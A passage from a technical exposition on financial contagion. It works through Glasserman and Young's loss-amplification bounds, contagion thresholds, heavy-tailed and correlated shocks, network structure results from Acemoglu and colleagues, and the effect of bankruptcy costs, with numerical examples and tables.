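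The assumption about tails affects the result more. It can be weakened a little to include some distributions without an increasing failure rate, because the proof uses a weaker property of averages. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) places this property several steps below an increasing failure rate in a chain of implications. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, because a bank's expected further loss is the same however much it has already lost. With heavy tails, the expected further loss grows as the loss does, and the proof fails. If defaulting banks went on to lose five times their usual average loss, the limit on the extra loss would be five times as high.

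The condition that β+ is below 1 can fail because of a single institution. The mortgage company in the chain owes all its debts to bank B, so its connectivity is 1 and the theorem gives no limit, although no depth in that chain exceeds 7/3. Specialised lenders that raise all their money from banks would cause the same problem in practice. An analyst who knew the whole network could calculate the depths with every institution in default and use the largest in place of 1/(1 − β+), but the theorem is attractive mainly because it doesn't require this knowledge. Even when β+ is below 1, a value close to 1 makes the limit very high. As Duarte and Jones point out, a high limit is uninformative because the true extra loss could still be zero.

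Like the conservation result, the proof relies on frictionless clearing rules. Replacing 1 − β+ with 1 − (1 + γ)β+, where γ is the bankruptcy cost factor, accounts for bankruptcy costs, but fire sales change the shocks themselves.

Finally, the model assumes that debts are fixed. Duarte and Jones note that it has no injections of cash or capital, and no renegotiation even where it would benefit both sides. Allowing for rescues would reduce losses. Allowing lenders to withdraw is more of a problem, because withdrawals lower the connectivity multiplier and so make the network look safer. Duarte and Jones estimate that American institutions sharply reduced their claims on one another in 2008, which lowered the multiplier just as default probabilities were rising. Less lending does mean smaller losses when a borrower defaults, but losing funding may cause the borrower to default.

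### Shocks that arrive together

The theorem does not require shocks to be independent, although correlation can increase amplification. When a shock of 20 hits only the centre of the original five-bank network, 2.86 reaches the outer banks, and their net worth absorbs it. Total write-downs are therefore 20, the same as in the copy without links.

Now suppose each outer bank has also lost 5 on its own mortgages, which uses up its net worth. The same 2.86 then passes in full to the outer banks' creditors, who write it down a second time. Write-downs total 42.86, compared with 40 in the copy, a ratio of 1.07.

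The limit holds even when shocks to different institutions are correlated. The proof treats the net worth of institutions that default only because of others as already gone before the losses arrive, and the limit on depth holds even if every institution defaults at once. This leaves a sum with one term for each institution, and each term depends only on the probabilities of that institution's own shock. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the shocks are correlated. Correlation also leaves expected losses in the copy unchanged. It can therefore move the true ratio closer to the limit but not above it.

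### A small average and a severe crisis

Amplification can be large in a crisis even when the limit on the average is low. When nobody defaults, the network and the copy have the same losses, and these losses count in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. When a bank does default, its net worth absorbs the first part of the loss. Under the theorem's assumption about tails, at most a fraction δ of a bank's expected loss lies beyond its net worth, and only this fraction can lead to repeated write-downs.

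A bank whose loss follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 needs a net worth of about 4.6 for its chance of direct default to be 1 percent. With β+ at 0.43, the tighter formula limits the extra expected loss from the network to 0.0075, or 0.75 percent of the bank's average loss. But when the bank defaults, its average loss is 5.6. Net worth absorbs 4.6 of this, and the remaining 1 can lead to write-downs of up to 1.75. The extra 0.75 is 13 percent of the 5.6 loss, almost eighteen times the 0.75 percent calculated across all cases.

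The inequality that comes before the averaging limits the ratio for a single shock to 1/(1 − β+), with no assumption about probabilities. With β+ at 0.43, the links could increase write-downs by as much as 75 percent in an extreme crisis, even though they add less than 1 percent on average. In the ring, this limit is 10, and the shock of 100 to the centre produces a ratio of 1.57.

Other models show the same combination of a low average and a severe worst case. In *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006) found that contagion among all Austrian banks was rare but could wipe out a major part of the banking system. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in a paper also called *Contagion in Financial Networks*, describe financial systems as robust yet fragile, and warn that a system's resilience to past shocks is a poor guide to how it will cope with the next one. *Network and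 Risk Analysis of Surety Bonds* (2025) studied contractors whose work insurers guarantee. Links between the contractors raised the expected loss by only 1.89 percent but made very large losses more likely, so an insurer that ignored the links might hold too little capital.

An insurer setting a premium needs the average loss, but a regulator deciding how much capital banks should hold needs to know about the bad cases. It makes more sense for the regulator to ask for the largest loss that a shock of a given size could cause, as Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026) do in *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*.

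The average also changes as a crisis develops, because δ is the chance of default at the time. If every bank's δ rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, the published limit for European banks would rise from 1.75 percent to 17.5 percent, even if their debts stayed the same. For American institutions, Duarte and Jones estimated a limit close to zero before 2008 and about 25 percent in early 2009.

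## Large, concentrated and heavy-tailed shocks

The bound on expected losses does not show how often one bank's failure brings down others. Glasserman and Young address this with a second group of results, which also use only each institution's own accounts. These results are reassuring when banks are similar in size, but much less so when one bank is far larger than its neighbours or when extreme losses are common.

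### The smallest shock that can topple a group

Suppose that a shock of xᵢ hits institution i and nobody else, and that every institution was solvent beforehand. Let D be any group of other institutions. According to Glasserman and Young's Proposition 1, all of D can default only if

xᵢ ≥ wᵢ + (1/βᵢ) Σ wⱼ, summed over j in D

This follows from the limit on second-round losses derived earlier. If i fails, the shareholders of other members can lose at most βᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ). If every member of D defaults, D's shareholders lose everything, so D's total net worth is at most βᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ). Rearranging gives the threshold. The argument does not use the probabilities of the shocks or the pattern of debts.

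An institution cannot lose more than its outside assets, cᵢ. Putting cᵢ in place of xᵢ shows that i cannot topple D at all if

Σ wⱼ > wᵢβᵢ(λᵢ − 1)

The right side, which equals βᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ), is i's contagion index, the largest shortfall that i's own losses can pass on to the rest of the network. It is high for a large, highly leveraged bank that borrows heavily from other banks.

For the centre of the five-bank network, the index is 10 × 2/7 × 14 = 40. The outer banks' combined net worth is only 20, so contagion is possible. The threshold is 10 + 20 × 7/2 = 80, which is exactly the shock that exhausts the outer banks. (The 2013 paper compares 2 with 4 here, because it divides both sides by the centre's net worth.)

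If each outer bank owed outside creditors a little over 5 less, the four banks' combined net worth would exceed 40, and no shock to the centre could make them all fail. Lowering a single outer bank's debts by a little over 20 would raise the total just as much, but the other three would still fail once the shock passed 80. The formula's threshold for those three, 62.5, is too low because it allows for the possibility that the centre owes nothing to any bank besides them.

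The formula also does not account for outside creditors further along a chain. In the chain of three, it gives 11 as the loss needed to make both bank B and bank C fail. The true figure is 13, because B's depositors bear two thirds of B's shortfall.

### One large shock or several smaller ones

A shock of 80 may be possible but very unlikely. Glasserman and Young therefore compare the probabilities of two ways in which i and all of D might fail. In one, a single shock to i is large enough to bring down the rest. In the other, independent shocks bankrupt each institution directly. Contagion is weak if the second is more likely.

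Their Theorem 1 assumes that each institution loses a random fraction of its outside assets, and that these fractions are independent and follow the same beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. (Both parameters of the distribution must be at least 1.) Contagion from i to D is then weak if

Σ wⱼ / Σ (1/λⱼ) ≥ wᵢβᵢ(λᵢ − 1)

where both sums cover the members of D. Since 1/λⱼ is wⱼ/cⱼ, the left side is an average of the members' outside assets, weighted by 1/λⱼ. Contagion is therefore weak if the members of D hold, on average, outside assets at least as large as i's contagion index. In the five-bank network the two sides are 50 and 40, so contagion is weak.

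When all banks hold the same amount of outside assets, c, contagion is weak whatever the pattern of debts. The contagion index is then βᵢ(c − wᵢ), which cannot exceed c.

The proof is short if every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Let θ = w/c be the fraction that an institution can lose before it fails. Separate shocks bankrupt i and all of D with probability (1 − θᵢ) Π (1 − θⱼ), which is at least (1 − θᵢ)(1 − Σ θⱼ). By Proposition 1, contagion has a probability of at most 1 − θᵢ − Σ wⱼ/(βᵢcᵢ). The first probability is at least as large as the second if

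Σ wⱼ / (βᵢcᵢ) ≥ (1 − θᵢ) Σ θⱼ

and multiplying both sides by βᵢcᵢ turns this into the condition in the theorem. The family of distributions used earlier, in which a bank loses more than a fraction y with probability (1 − y)^q, raises both probabilities to the power q and leaves their order unchanged.

For the centre and the four outer banks, the probability of contagion is (7/15)^q, or about 0.47^q, and that of five separate failures is about 0.61^q. Glasserman and Young find that a q of around 20 best fits the loss distributions behind the international Basel capital rules for banks. At q = 20, the separate failures are about 230 times as likely as contagion.

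Glasserman and Young's survey applies the same reasoning to the chain of three. If the mortgage company has a 1 percent chance of direct default, the chance that its losses also cause bank B to default is below 1 in 10,000, and the chance that they cause both B and C to default is below 1 in 150,000.

Theorem 2 extends the result to any distribution with an increasing failure rate, including those in which a bank may lose all its outside assets. The contagion index in the condition becomes βᵢcᵢ, which is slightly larger but still below 50 for the centre, at 42.9. The proof again uses the comparison of new and used machines, which implies that a single loss of s + t is no more likely than two independent losses of s and t.

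Assuming that shocks are independent is unrealistic but cautious. Banks that hold similar loans tend to lose money together, which makes it more likely that several fail from their own losses but doesn't change the chance of one large shock at i.

The comparison is less cautious in another way, because it leaves out crises that combine direct losses and contagion. If each of the four outer banks has already lost 3 of its net worth of 5 on its own mortgages, a shock of 38 to the centre is enough to bankrupt them all, instead of 80. No outer bank would have failed from its own losses alone, so this case counts as neither contagion from a single shock nor a set of separate failures. The survey acknowledges that its analysis of single shocks is partial for this reason.

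### The test on European banks

Glasserman and Young applied these conditions to data from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test, which covered 90 banks in 21 countries. They dropped the ten smallest banks and any country with only one bank, which left 76 banks. The data included each bank's claims on other banks but not its debts to them, so they assumed the two were equal.

The averages for the 50 largest banks were 24.9 for λ, 14.9 percent for β and 3.2 for β(λ − 1). A typical bank therefore could not topple a group whose combined net worth was more than 3.2 times its own, unless losses also spread in some other way.

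They then tested whether contagion from each of the five largest banks to pairs of banks of neighbouring size was weak. They divided the left side of the condition in Theorem 1 by the right side, so a ratio above 1 means that contagion is weak. For contagion from BNP Paribas to Deutsche Bank and HSBC, the ratio was 18.64. The condition would fail only if BNP Paribas's β were at least 85.7 percent, and the estimate was 4.6 percent. This wide margin is reassuring because the estimates of β are rough.

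The condition failed only for pairs in the lower part of the list. It failed for 19 pairs when Deutsche Bank was the source, 20 for HSBC, one for BNP Paribas and none for Barclays or Crédit Agricole. A second test, within countries, paired each bank with the two smallest banks in its national group. Some of the results are below, with contagion indices calculated from the same accounts:

| Source of contagion | Outside assets (€ billion) | β | Contagion index (€ billion) | Ratio for the two smallest banks in its country |
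|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | 1,711 | 10.4% | 174 | 0.5 |
| Barclays | 1,672 | 3.2% | 52 | 12.3 |
| Santander | 1,172 | 4.4% | 49 | 0.4 |
| Commerzbank | 633 | 18.6% | 113 | 0.8 |
| BBVA | 430 | 21.4% | 87 | 0.2 |
| Danske Bank | 327 | 19.6% | 61 | 0.4 |
| Bankia | 288 | 12.6% | 35 | 0.6 |

Deutsche Bank and Barclays had almost the same outside assets, but Deutsche Bank's contagion index was more than three times as high because it relied more on other banks for funding. Barclays' ratio is also high because the British group contained only four banks, all of them large. The two smallest Spanish banks had outside assets of about €20 billion each, so even Bankia failed the test.

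A ratio below 1 does not show that contagion is the more likely cause of failure. Deutsche Bank's ratio of 0.5 is for Landesbank Berlin and DekaBank, which had a combined net worth of €8.5 billion. By Proposition 1, Deutsche Bank would have had to lose at least €113 billion, or 6.6 percent of its outside assets, to make both fail. When q is 20, a loss of that size is about 2.8 times as likely as three separate failures.

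But this assumes that the two small banks bear every euro of loss that Deutsche Bank passes to other banks. If they held a tenth of its debts to other banks, losses on their direct claims could not bankrupt both of them until Deutsche Bank had lost about €850 billion, half of its outside assets. Finding out which case applies requires data on how much each bank owes to each of the others.

### Heavy tails

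A distribution has a heavy tail if very large losses are much more common than under an exponential distribution. A single extreme shock can then be much more likely than several moderate ones.

Suppose that a bank's loss exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)², a form of the Pareto distribution. Two banks, i and j, each have a net worth of 99, so each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of direct default. If their losses are independent, the chance that both default directly is 1 in 100 million. But the chance that i's loss exceeds 198, the two banks' combined net worth, is 1 in 39,601.

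A loss of 198 is enough to topple j only if i owes all its debts to j. If i's β is 2/7, like the centre's, i must lose at least 445.5. The chance of a loss that large is about 1 in 200,000, still 500 times the chance of two separate failures. With exponential losses and the same 1 in 10,000 chance of direct default, the chance would be 1 in a billion billion. The threshold in Proposition 1 and the rule that i cannot topple a group whose net worth exceeds i's contagion index are the same for any distribution. Heavy tails only make a shock more likely to reach the threshold.

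Losses in a real crisis are unlikely to be independent, and dependence can reverse the comparison. Suppose a crisis has a random severity, which sets the average loss for all banks. Each bank's loss follows an exponential distribution with that average. With a suitable distribution of severities, each bank's loss follows the same Pareto distribution as before, but the chance that both banks lose more than 99 is now 1 in 39,601, because a severe crisis tends to hit both.

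| Losses | Both banks default directly | i topples j, β = 1 | i topples j, β = 2/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, independent | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Pareto, independent | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 39,601 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Pareto, shared severity | 1 in 39,601 | 1 in 39,601 | 1 in 200,000 |

With a shared severity and a β of 2/7, contagion is only a fifth as likely as two direct defaults.

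Glasserman and Young's Proposition 2 makes this point with the squares of variables from a multivariate Student t distribution, which also share a random factor. It states that direct defaults are at least as likely as a single shock larger than the banks' combined net worth. The inequality printed in the December 2013 version is too strong. With four degrees of freedom and two banks that each have a net worth of 1, the probability that one bank's shock exceeds 2 is 0.23, but the probability that both banks' shocks exceed 1 is only 0.17. The conclusion still holds in this example at a realistic connectivity of β = 0.43, where contagion requires a shock of more than 3.3, which has a probability of 0.14.

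The assumption about tails in the theorem on expected losses applies to each bank separately, so dependence between banks' shocks cannot make up for a violation. In the Pareto example, the average loss is 1, but a bank that has already lost 99 will lose another 100 on average. The theorem's limit on the extra loss from the network is therefore 100 times too low. Capping losses at the bank's outside assets, with a λ of 15, reduces the average further loss only from 100 to 93.

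### When more links stop helping

Proposition 1 holds for any pattern of debts, so it cannot show which patterns are safer. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) finds that this depends on the size of the shock.

In the model, each of n banks owes y to other banks and is owed y by them. Each bank also owes v to outside creditors, who are paid before other banks. Its project normally pays a, which is more than v, so it has a surplus of a − v to absorb losses. A shock reduces the payment from one bank's project by ε. In the basic version, a bank that cannot pay its debts must abandon its project and loses a later return, so the paper compares networks by the number of defaults.

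They begin with two extreme networks. In a ring, each bank owes everything to one other bank. In a complete network, each bank divides its debts equally among all the others. If y is large enough, the outcome depends on whether the shock exceeds the combined surplus of all the banks,

ε* = n(a − v)

Below this threshold, the complete network is the safest and the ring is the most fragile. Above it, every bank defaults in both networks, but fewer default in a network whose parts are only weakly linked.

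Suppose there are ten banks, with a = 21, v = 20 and y = 20. Each bank has a surplus of 1, so the threshold is 10. A shock of 8 hits one bank, which uses its surplus and falls 7 short on its debts to other banks. In the ring, the next bank absorbs 1 and passes on 6, the one after that absorbs 1 and passes on 5, and so on until seven banks have defaulted. In the complete network, the other nine banks lose 7/9 each, which their surpluses cover.

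A shock of 15 exceeds the ten banks' combined surplus. Every bank defaults in both networks, and the outside creditors of the bank that took the shock lose the remaining 5. If the banks had formed two separate groups of five, only one group would have failed.

| Network of ten banks | Defaults, shock of 8 | Outside creditors' loss | Defaults, shock of 15 | Outside creditors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
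| Ring | 7 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Two complete groups of five | 5 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the switch by the model's two shock absorbers, other banks' surpluses and the claims of outside creditors. Dense links make the best use of the surpluses. Weak links confine the loss to fewer banks, so the failing bank's outside creditors must bear more of it. Separating the groups therefore saves five banks from a shock of 15, but outside creditors lose another 5. This is an improvement in the model because money that outside creditors lose to shareholders is only a transfer, while an abandoned project is a real loss.

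The same switch occurs when several banks take shocks at once. With p equal shocks, the threshold for each is n(a − v)/p, so two shocks of 8 would bring down the whole complete network, although it can absorb one. The threshold is also lower, relative to size, for a larger bank. If one bank were twice as large as each of the other nine, a loss of 5.5 per unit of its size would reach the threshold, instead of 10.

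For networks between these extremes, Acemoglu and colleagues define the harmonic distance from bank i to the bank j that takes the shock:

mᵢⱼ = 1 + Σ (yᵢₖ / y) mₖⱼ, summed over k other than j

Here yᵢₖ is what k owes to i. Like node depth, this distance is an average number of steps. Starting from i, we move to one of its borrowers at random, with probability proportional to what each owes i, and repeat from there until we reach j. If j pays nothing to other banks, every bank whose distance to j is below some threshold defaults.

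In the ten-bank example, a defaulting bank at distance m from the shocked bank can pay other banks only m times its surplus of 1. Each bank owes 20, so banks at distances below 20 default. Every distance is 9 in the complete network, and distances range from 1 to 9 in the ring, so all the banks default in both. A bank in a separate group is infinitely far away and survives. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that standard measures of centrality may not identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

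### Who gets paid first

Acemoglu and colleagues' model is more prone to contagion than Glasserman and Young's because it ranks outside creditors ahead of other banks. Other banks therefore bear the whole of a shortfall until their claims are worth nothing, whereas in Glasserman and Young's model all creditors rank equally and outside creditors bear their share from the start.

In the five-bank network, a shock of 30 would be enough to exhaust the outer banks if the centre's outside creditors ranked first. The first 10 would use up the centre's net worth, and the next 20 would fall entirely on the outer banks. Under the beta distributions used above, the probability of contagion would be 0.8^q, compared with 0.61^q for five separate failures, so contagion would no longer be weak.

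Glasserman and Young object to ranking creditors by type. Both banks and outsiders hold bank debt and deposits, so an outside creditor does not necessarily rank ahead of a bank. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that without senior outside claims, Glasserman and Young's model implicitly limits the size of shocks and therefore the extent of contagion.

The five-bank example suggests that the order of payment matters more than the limit on shocks. The centre can pass on losses of at most 40 under either rule. It passes on all 40 after a shock of 50 if outside creditors are paid first, but only after losing all 150 of its outside assets if all creditors are treated equally.

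Glasserman and Young's objection is fair for bonds that banks and pension funds hold on the same terms. It is weaker for secured loans, such as those that money market funds make to banks, which Acemoglu and colleagues give as an example of senior debt. If a bank has taken out many such loans, β understates how much of the first losses other banks will bear. A cautious analyst could set β to 1 in Proposition 1, which gives the correct threshold of 30 for the centre.

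### Concentrated debts

Banks can also reduce their exposure to one another's failures by lending to more borrowers. *Liability Concentration and Systemic Losses in Financial Networks* (Capponi, Chen and Yao, 2016) compares networks in which banks have the same total debts but differ in how evenly they divide them among their creditors. It finds that concentration can reduce or increase losses, depending on which banks are short of money.

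Capponi, Chen and Yao call a network balancing if asset values vary less across banks than debts do, and unbalancing if they vary more. The proofs in their e-companion show that in a balancing network, the banks with the largest debts have the largest shortfalls. Under their conditions, concentration reduces total shortfalls by directing more of each payment to those banks. In an unbalancing network, the banks with the smallest debts have the largest shortfalls, and concentration takes money away from them.

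The banking sectors of eight European countries formed a network that was unbalancing, or close to it, throughout the period studied. The study presents this as support for limiting how much a bank may lend to any one borrower. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the international standards, has such a rule. According to Glasserman and Young's survey, it caps a bank's exposure to one borrower at 25 percent of the bank's core capital, and the committee had proposed 15 percent for the largest global banks. At 25 percent, at least four borrowers would have to fail and repay nothing to wipe out the lender's core capital. An outer bank in the five-bank network, which has lent the centre twice its own net worth, would be far over the limit.

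Such a rule protects a bank from one failure but not from several at once. In the random networks that Gai and Kapadia studied, each bank spreads its lending evenly over its borrowers. A bank with eight borrowers and capital equal to a fifth of its loans to other banks survives if one borrower fails, but not if two do. More links therefore make a first failure less likely to spread. But if it does spread, they make the surviving banks more likely to have lent to two or more of the failed ones.

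Gai and Kapadia assume that lenders recover nothing from a bank in default. Under this assumption, even a small shortfall at a bank costs its lenders their entire loans, so the threshold in Proposition 1 no longer applies.

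## Bankruptcy costs

Every result so far assumes that default itself costs nothing. If fees, delays and hurried sales destroy some of a defaulting institution's value, the final loss is larger than the initial shock.

The conservation argument shows how much larger. Let kᵢ be the value that i's default destroys. This adds a third term to i's losses:

xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ + kᵢ = sᵢ + (wᵢ − eᵢ)

Adding up these equations for all institutions, as before, gives

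final loss = Σ xᵢ + Σ kᵢ

The final loss is the shock plus all bankruptcy costs. It now depends on the pattern of debts, which determines who defaults and by how much. But a bank that fails from its own losses incurs these costs even if it has no links, so the network causes only some of the added loss.

### Costs that grow with the gap

To calculate the costs, we need a rule for kᵢ. Glasserman and Young start from the gap between what a defaulting institution owes and what it has. Each unit of this gap destroys a further γ units of value, up to the point where nothing is left. They chose this form because it is easy to analyse and makes a large failure much more costly than a near miss. The shortfall becomes

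sᵢ = min( p̄ᵢ , (1 + γ) max( 0 , xᵢ − wᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ ) )

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the centre of the five-bank network loses 40. It has 110 left to pay debts of 140, a gap of 30. Bankruptcy destroys another 15, so the creditors receive 95 and the shortfall is 45. The centre's shareholders lose 10, its outside creditors lose 32.14 and the outer banks' shareholders lose 12.86. The final loss is 55, which is the shock of 40 plus the bankruptcy cost of 15.

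Bankruptcy costs also reduce the shock needed to make the outer banks fail. These banks fail when the centre's shortfall exceeds 70, which without costs requires a shock of more than 80. With γ at 0.5, a gap of 46.7 before costs produces a shortfall of 70, so the threshold falls to 56.7. Glasserman and Young use a shock of 57, which leaves a gap of 47 and a shortfall of 70.5.

The argument behind Proposition 1 gives the same threshold if we replace βᵢ with (1 + γ)βᵢ:

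xᵢ ≥ wᵢ + Σ wⱼ / [ (1 + γ)βᵢ ], summed over j in D

This holds for any pattern of debts, as long as (1 + γ)β is at most 1 at every institution. Under the same condition, contagion is still weak if all banks hold the same amount of outside assets and their shocks follow the beta distributions of Theorem 1.

For the five banks, which differ in size, bankruptcy costs reverse the earlier comparison. They raise the probability of contagion from about 0.47^q to 0.62^q, just above the 0.61^q for five separate failures. At q = 20, contagion is about 1.4 times as likely as the separate failures, whereas without the costs the separate failures were about 230 times as likely as contagion. The two probabilities are equal when γ is about 0.45. Glasserman and Young consider even 0.5 quite large, and conclude that it takes heavy bankruptcy costs to overcome weak contagion.

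### The bound with proportional costs

Proportional costs change the theorem on expected losses in two ways. The first is that losses grow as they pass between defaulters. A unit of shortfall at one bank can now add up to (1 + γ)β+ to the shortfalls of other defaulting banks, instead of β+, because each of those banks enlarges the loss it receives. Node depth becomes the sum of row i of the series

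I + (1 + γ)A_D + (1 + γ)²A_D² + …

and its upper limit rises from 1/(1 − β+) to 1/[1 − (1 + γ)β+]. Glasserman and Young call 1 − β+ the rate of dissipation, since at least this share of each shortfall leaves the network at every step. Costs reduce the rate to 1 − (1 + γ)β+. With β+ at 0.43 and γ at 0.5, it falls from 0.57 to 0.355, and the limit on depth rises from 1.75 to 2.82.

The second change is that the first default in a chain also has costs. This multiplies the initial excess, xᵢ − wᵢ, by 1 + γ before anything passes on. Carrying both changes through the proof gives

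amplification ratio ≤ 1 + (1 + γ) Σ δᵢcᵢ / { [1 − (1 + γ)β+] Σ cᵢ }

If no bank has more than a 1 percent chance of direct default, the limit on the extra expected loss is 1.5 × 0.01/0.355, or 4.2 percent. Glasserman and Young state this figure in their 2013 paper, but their formula in Corollary 4 omits the factor 1 + γ from the numerator and gives only 2.8 percent. They also omit the factor from the formula in their survey, although they include it in the bound on total shortfalls just before that formula.

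Without the missing factor, the printed limit can be too low. Suppose that identical banks, each with a β of 0.6 and an outside leverage of 25, all suffer the same shock at once. If losses follow the beta family used earlier, γ is 0.5, and the chance of default is 1 percent, the extra expected loss is about 13 percent. This exceeds the printed limit of 10 percent but is within the corrected limit of 15 percent.

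For the European figures, by contrast, even 4.2 percent is generous. It treats the costs of a bank's own failure as an effect of the network, although the copy without links would bear them too. If we include those costs in the copy and keep the first term of the proof exact, as in the tighter formula derived earlier, the limit falls to 2.7 percent. (This assumes that no defaulting bank is left with nothing to pay.)

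| Bankruptcy cost factor, γ | (1 + γ)β+ for β+ = 0.43 | Limit on extra expected loss, δ = 1% | Limit with the same costs in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 1.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 14% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 41% | 38% |
| 1.33 | 1 | none | none |

The limit rises slowly at first, then very fast as (1 + γ)β+ approaches 1. At 1, each round of losses among defaulting banks can be as large as the one before, so the series for depth need not converge and the theorem gives no limit. Losses are then certain to stop only when the banks have nothing left to pay. Glasserman and Young's survey describes this point as the boundary between two regimes. Below it, more of each loss leaves the network than bankruptcy adds.

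With β+ at 0.43, γ would have to be about 1.33 to reach the boundary, so each euro of gap would destroy another €1.33. Glasserman and Young say this is hardly a constraint. The constraint is much tighter for banks that owe each other more. In the five-bank network with a ring of debts of 495, the outer banks have a β of 0.9, and a γ of 0.11 is enough to reach the boundary.

### Costs that jump at default

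Under the proportional rule, a bank that falls one euro short of its debts costs its creditors only one euro in total. Real bankruptcies also require paying lawyers and administrators, however small the shortfall. *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) models the costs that arise when a failing bank has to call in its loans. In the version described in Glasserman and Young's survey, once a bank defaults, its creditors receive only a fraction θ of its remaining assets.

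Suppose θ is 80 percent. If the centre loses exactly 10, it can still pay everyone, and the final loss is 10. If it loses slightly more, it defaults with assets of almost 140, of which creditors receive 112. Shareholders lose 10 and bankruptcy destroys 28, so the final loss is 38. Outside creditors bear 20 of the 28, and the outer banks lose 2 each, which their net worth absorbs.

Here are the final losses for several shocks to the centre, with the same rule applied to every bank:

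| Shock to the centre | 10 | Just over 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No costs | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| γ = 0.5, connected network | 10 | 10 | 55 | 85.7 | 120 |
| γ = 0.5, copy without links | 10 | 10 | 55 | 85 | 115 |
| 80% recovery, connected network | 10 | 38 | 62 | 78 | 137.2 |
| 80% recovery, copy without links | 10 | 38 | 62 | 78 | 94 |

The links add nothing to the loss of 38, because the centre's bankruptcy would cost the same in the copy. The links increase the loss only once the shock passes 62.5. The outer banks, each with assets of 55, then default too, and each default destroys 11. The final loss jumps from 80 to 124 in the network but stays at 80 in the copy.

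With a jump, the final loss can exceed any fixed multiple of the shock. If the centre's net worth were 1 instead of 10, with the same debts, a shock just over 1 would cause a loss of 29. With a net worth of 0.1, a shock just over 0.1 would cause a loss of 28.1, which is 281 times as large. Glasserman and Young's proof relies on shortfalls growing in proportion to the amount by which losses exceed net worth. With a jump, the centre's shortfall is already 28 when that amount is close to zero.

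The difference is also large on average. Suppose the centre's losses follow the same beta family and it has a 1 percent chance of direct default. Its expected loss is then about 2.2, and its average gap when it defaults is only about 2.1. With a γ of 0.5, bankruptcy costs destroy about 1 per default, which adds 0.5 percent to the expected loss. With a recovery rate of 80 percent, they destroy nearly 28 per default, which adds 12 percent. The finding that bankruptcy costs must be very large to matter much depends heavily on the assumption that small gaps cause only small bankruptcy costs.

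Glasserman and Young say in a footnote that Rogers and Veraart's rule gives qualitatively similar results if claims on other banks are a realistic fraction of a bank's assets. This is plausible when only one bank suffers a shock. The 12 percent also appears in the copy, and the centre is extremely unlikely to lose the 62.5 needed to bring down healthy neighbours.

It is less plausible when the neighbours are already weak. If each outer bank has lost 4 of its net worth of 5 on its own mortgages, the same shock of just over 10 to the centre makes all five banks default. Direct losses total 26. With 80 percent recovery, the final loss is 97.2 in the network and 54 in the copy. With γ at 0.5, it is 26 in both, because the centre's gap is close to zero.

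*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) also studies failures that cause sudden drops in value. It finds that spreading claims over more counterparties first makes cascades more likely, because it connects previously separate institutions. Beyond some point it makes cascades less likely, because each institution depends less on any one counterparty. Gai and Kapadia's model, in which banks recover nothing from failed counterparties, has a similar trade-off.

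### Several consistent outcomes

With bankruptcy costs, the same balance sheets can have more than one set of clearing payments. In the five-bank network with a ring of debts of 55, each outer bank owes 110, half of it to the next bank. No shock occurs, and the centre pays in full. If every outer bank pays its 110, each has assets of 115 and remains solvent.

Now suppose that creditors recover 80 percent of a defaulting bank's assets and each outer bank pays only 80. Each then receives 40 from its neighbour instead of 55, so its assets are 50 + 10 + 40 = 100. It owes 110, so it defaults, and its creditors receive 80 percent of 100, which is 80. Both sets of payments are therefore consistent. Under the second set, four banks fail and bankruptcy destroys 80, although no borrower outside the network has missed a payment.

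Without bankruptcy costs, the second outcome could not happen. If every outer bank paid 80, each would still have assets of 100 and could pay 100. Its neighbour could then pay more, and payments would rise until every bank had paid in full. The jump prevents this recovery by destroying 20 at each bank. In this example, the second outcome exists whenever the debts in the ring exceed 25.

Proportional costs can have the same effect, but only if they are high enough. Glasserman and Young prove that clearing payments are unique if (1 + γ)β+ is below 1, the same condition that the bound requires. With a ring of 55 and γ at 0.5, (1 + γ)β+ is 0.75, so the only outcome is that every bank pays in full. With a ring of 495, it is 1.35, and three outcomes are possible without any shock: all four outer banks pay in full, all fall 21.4 short, or all pay nothing. In the last case, bankruptcy destroys 240,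 everything the four banks have, including their claims on the centre.

When a model has several outcomes, we need a rule for choosing between them. Rogers and Veraart show that one set of payments is the greatest, and that we can find it with a procedure like Eisenberg and Noe's, which starts by assuming that every bank is solvent and then adds defaulters. Choosing these payments is reasonable if a regulator can coordinate payments, but optimistic if banks withhold payments because they expect others to do the same. Loss estimates based on the greatest payments leave out this possibility.

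Rogers and Veraart also ask when a group of banks would have the means and the incentive to rescue a failing one. Suppose the centre loses 15, which leaves a gap of 5. Without bankruptcy costs, the centre's failure would cost the outer banks 1.43 in total, so they would not pay 5 to prevent it. With 80 percent recovery, it would cost them 9.14, so they would do better to fill the gap. They would still have to agree on who pays, since each would prefer the others to pay.

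### The size of real costs

In their survey, Glasserman and Young divide the costs of default into legal and administrative expenses, delays in payment, and the discounts needed to sell assets quickly. They find relatively little evidence on the size of these costs and little agreement on how to model them.

Bennett and Unal (2014) studied American banks that failed between 1986 and 2007. For the 25 largest, legal and administrative costs ranged from 0.33 to 13.19 percent of the book value of assets at failure, with a median of 5.69 percent. These figures exclude losses from delays and discounts, so total costs were probably higher.

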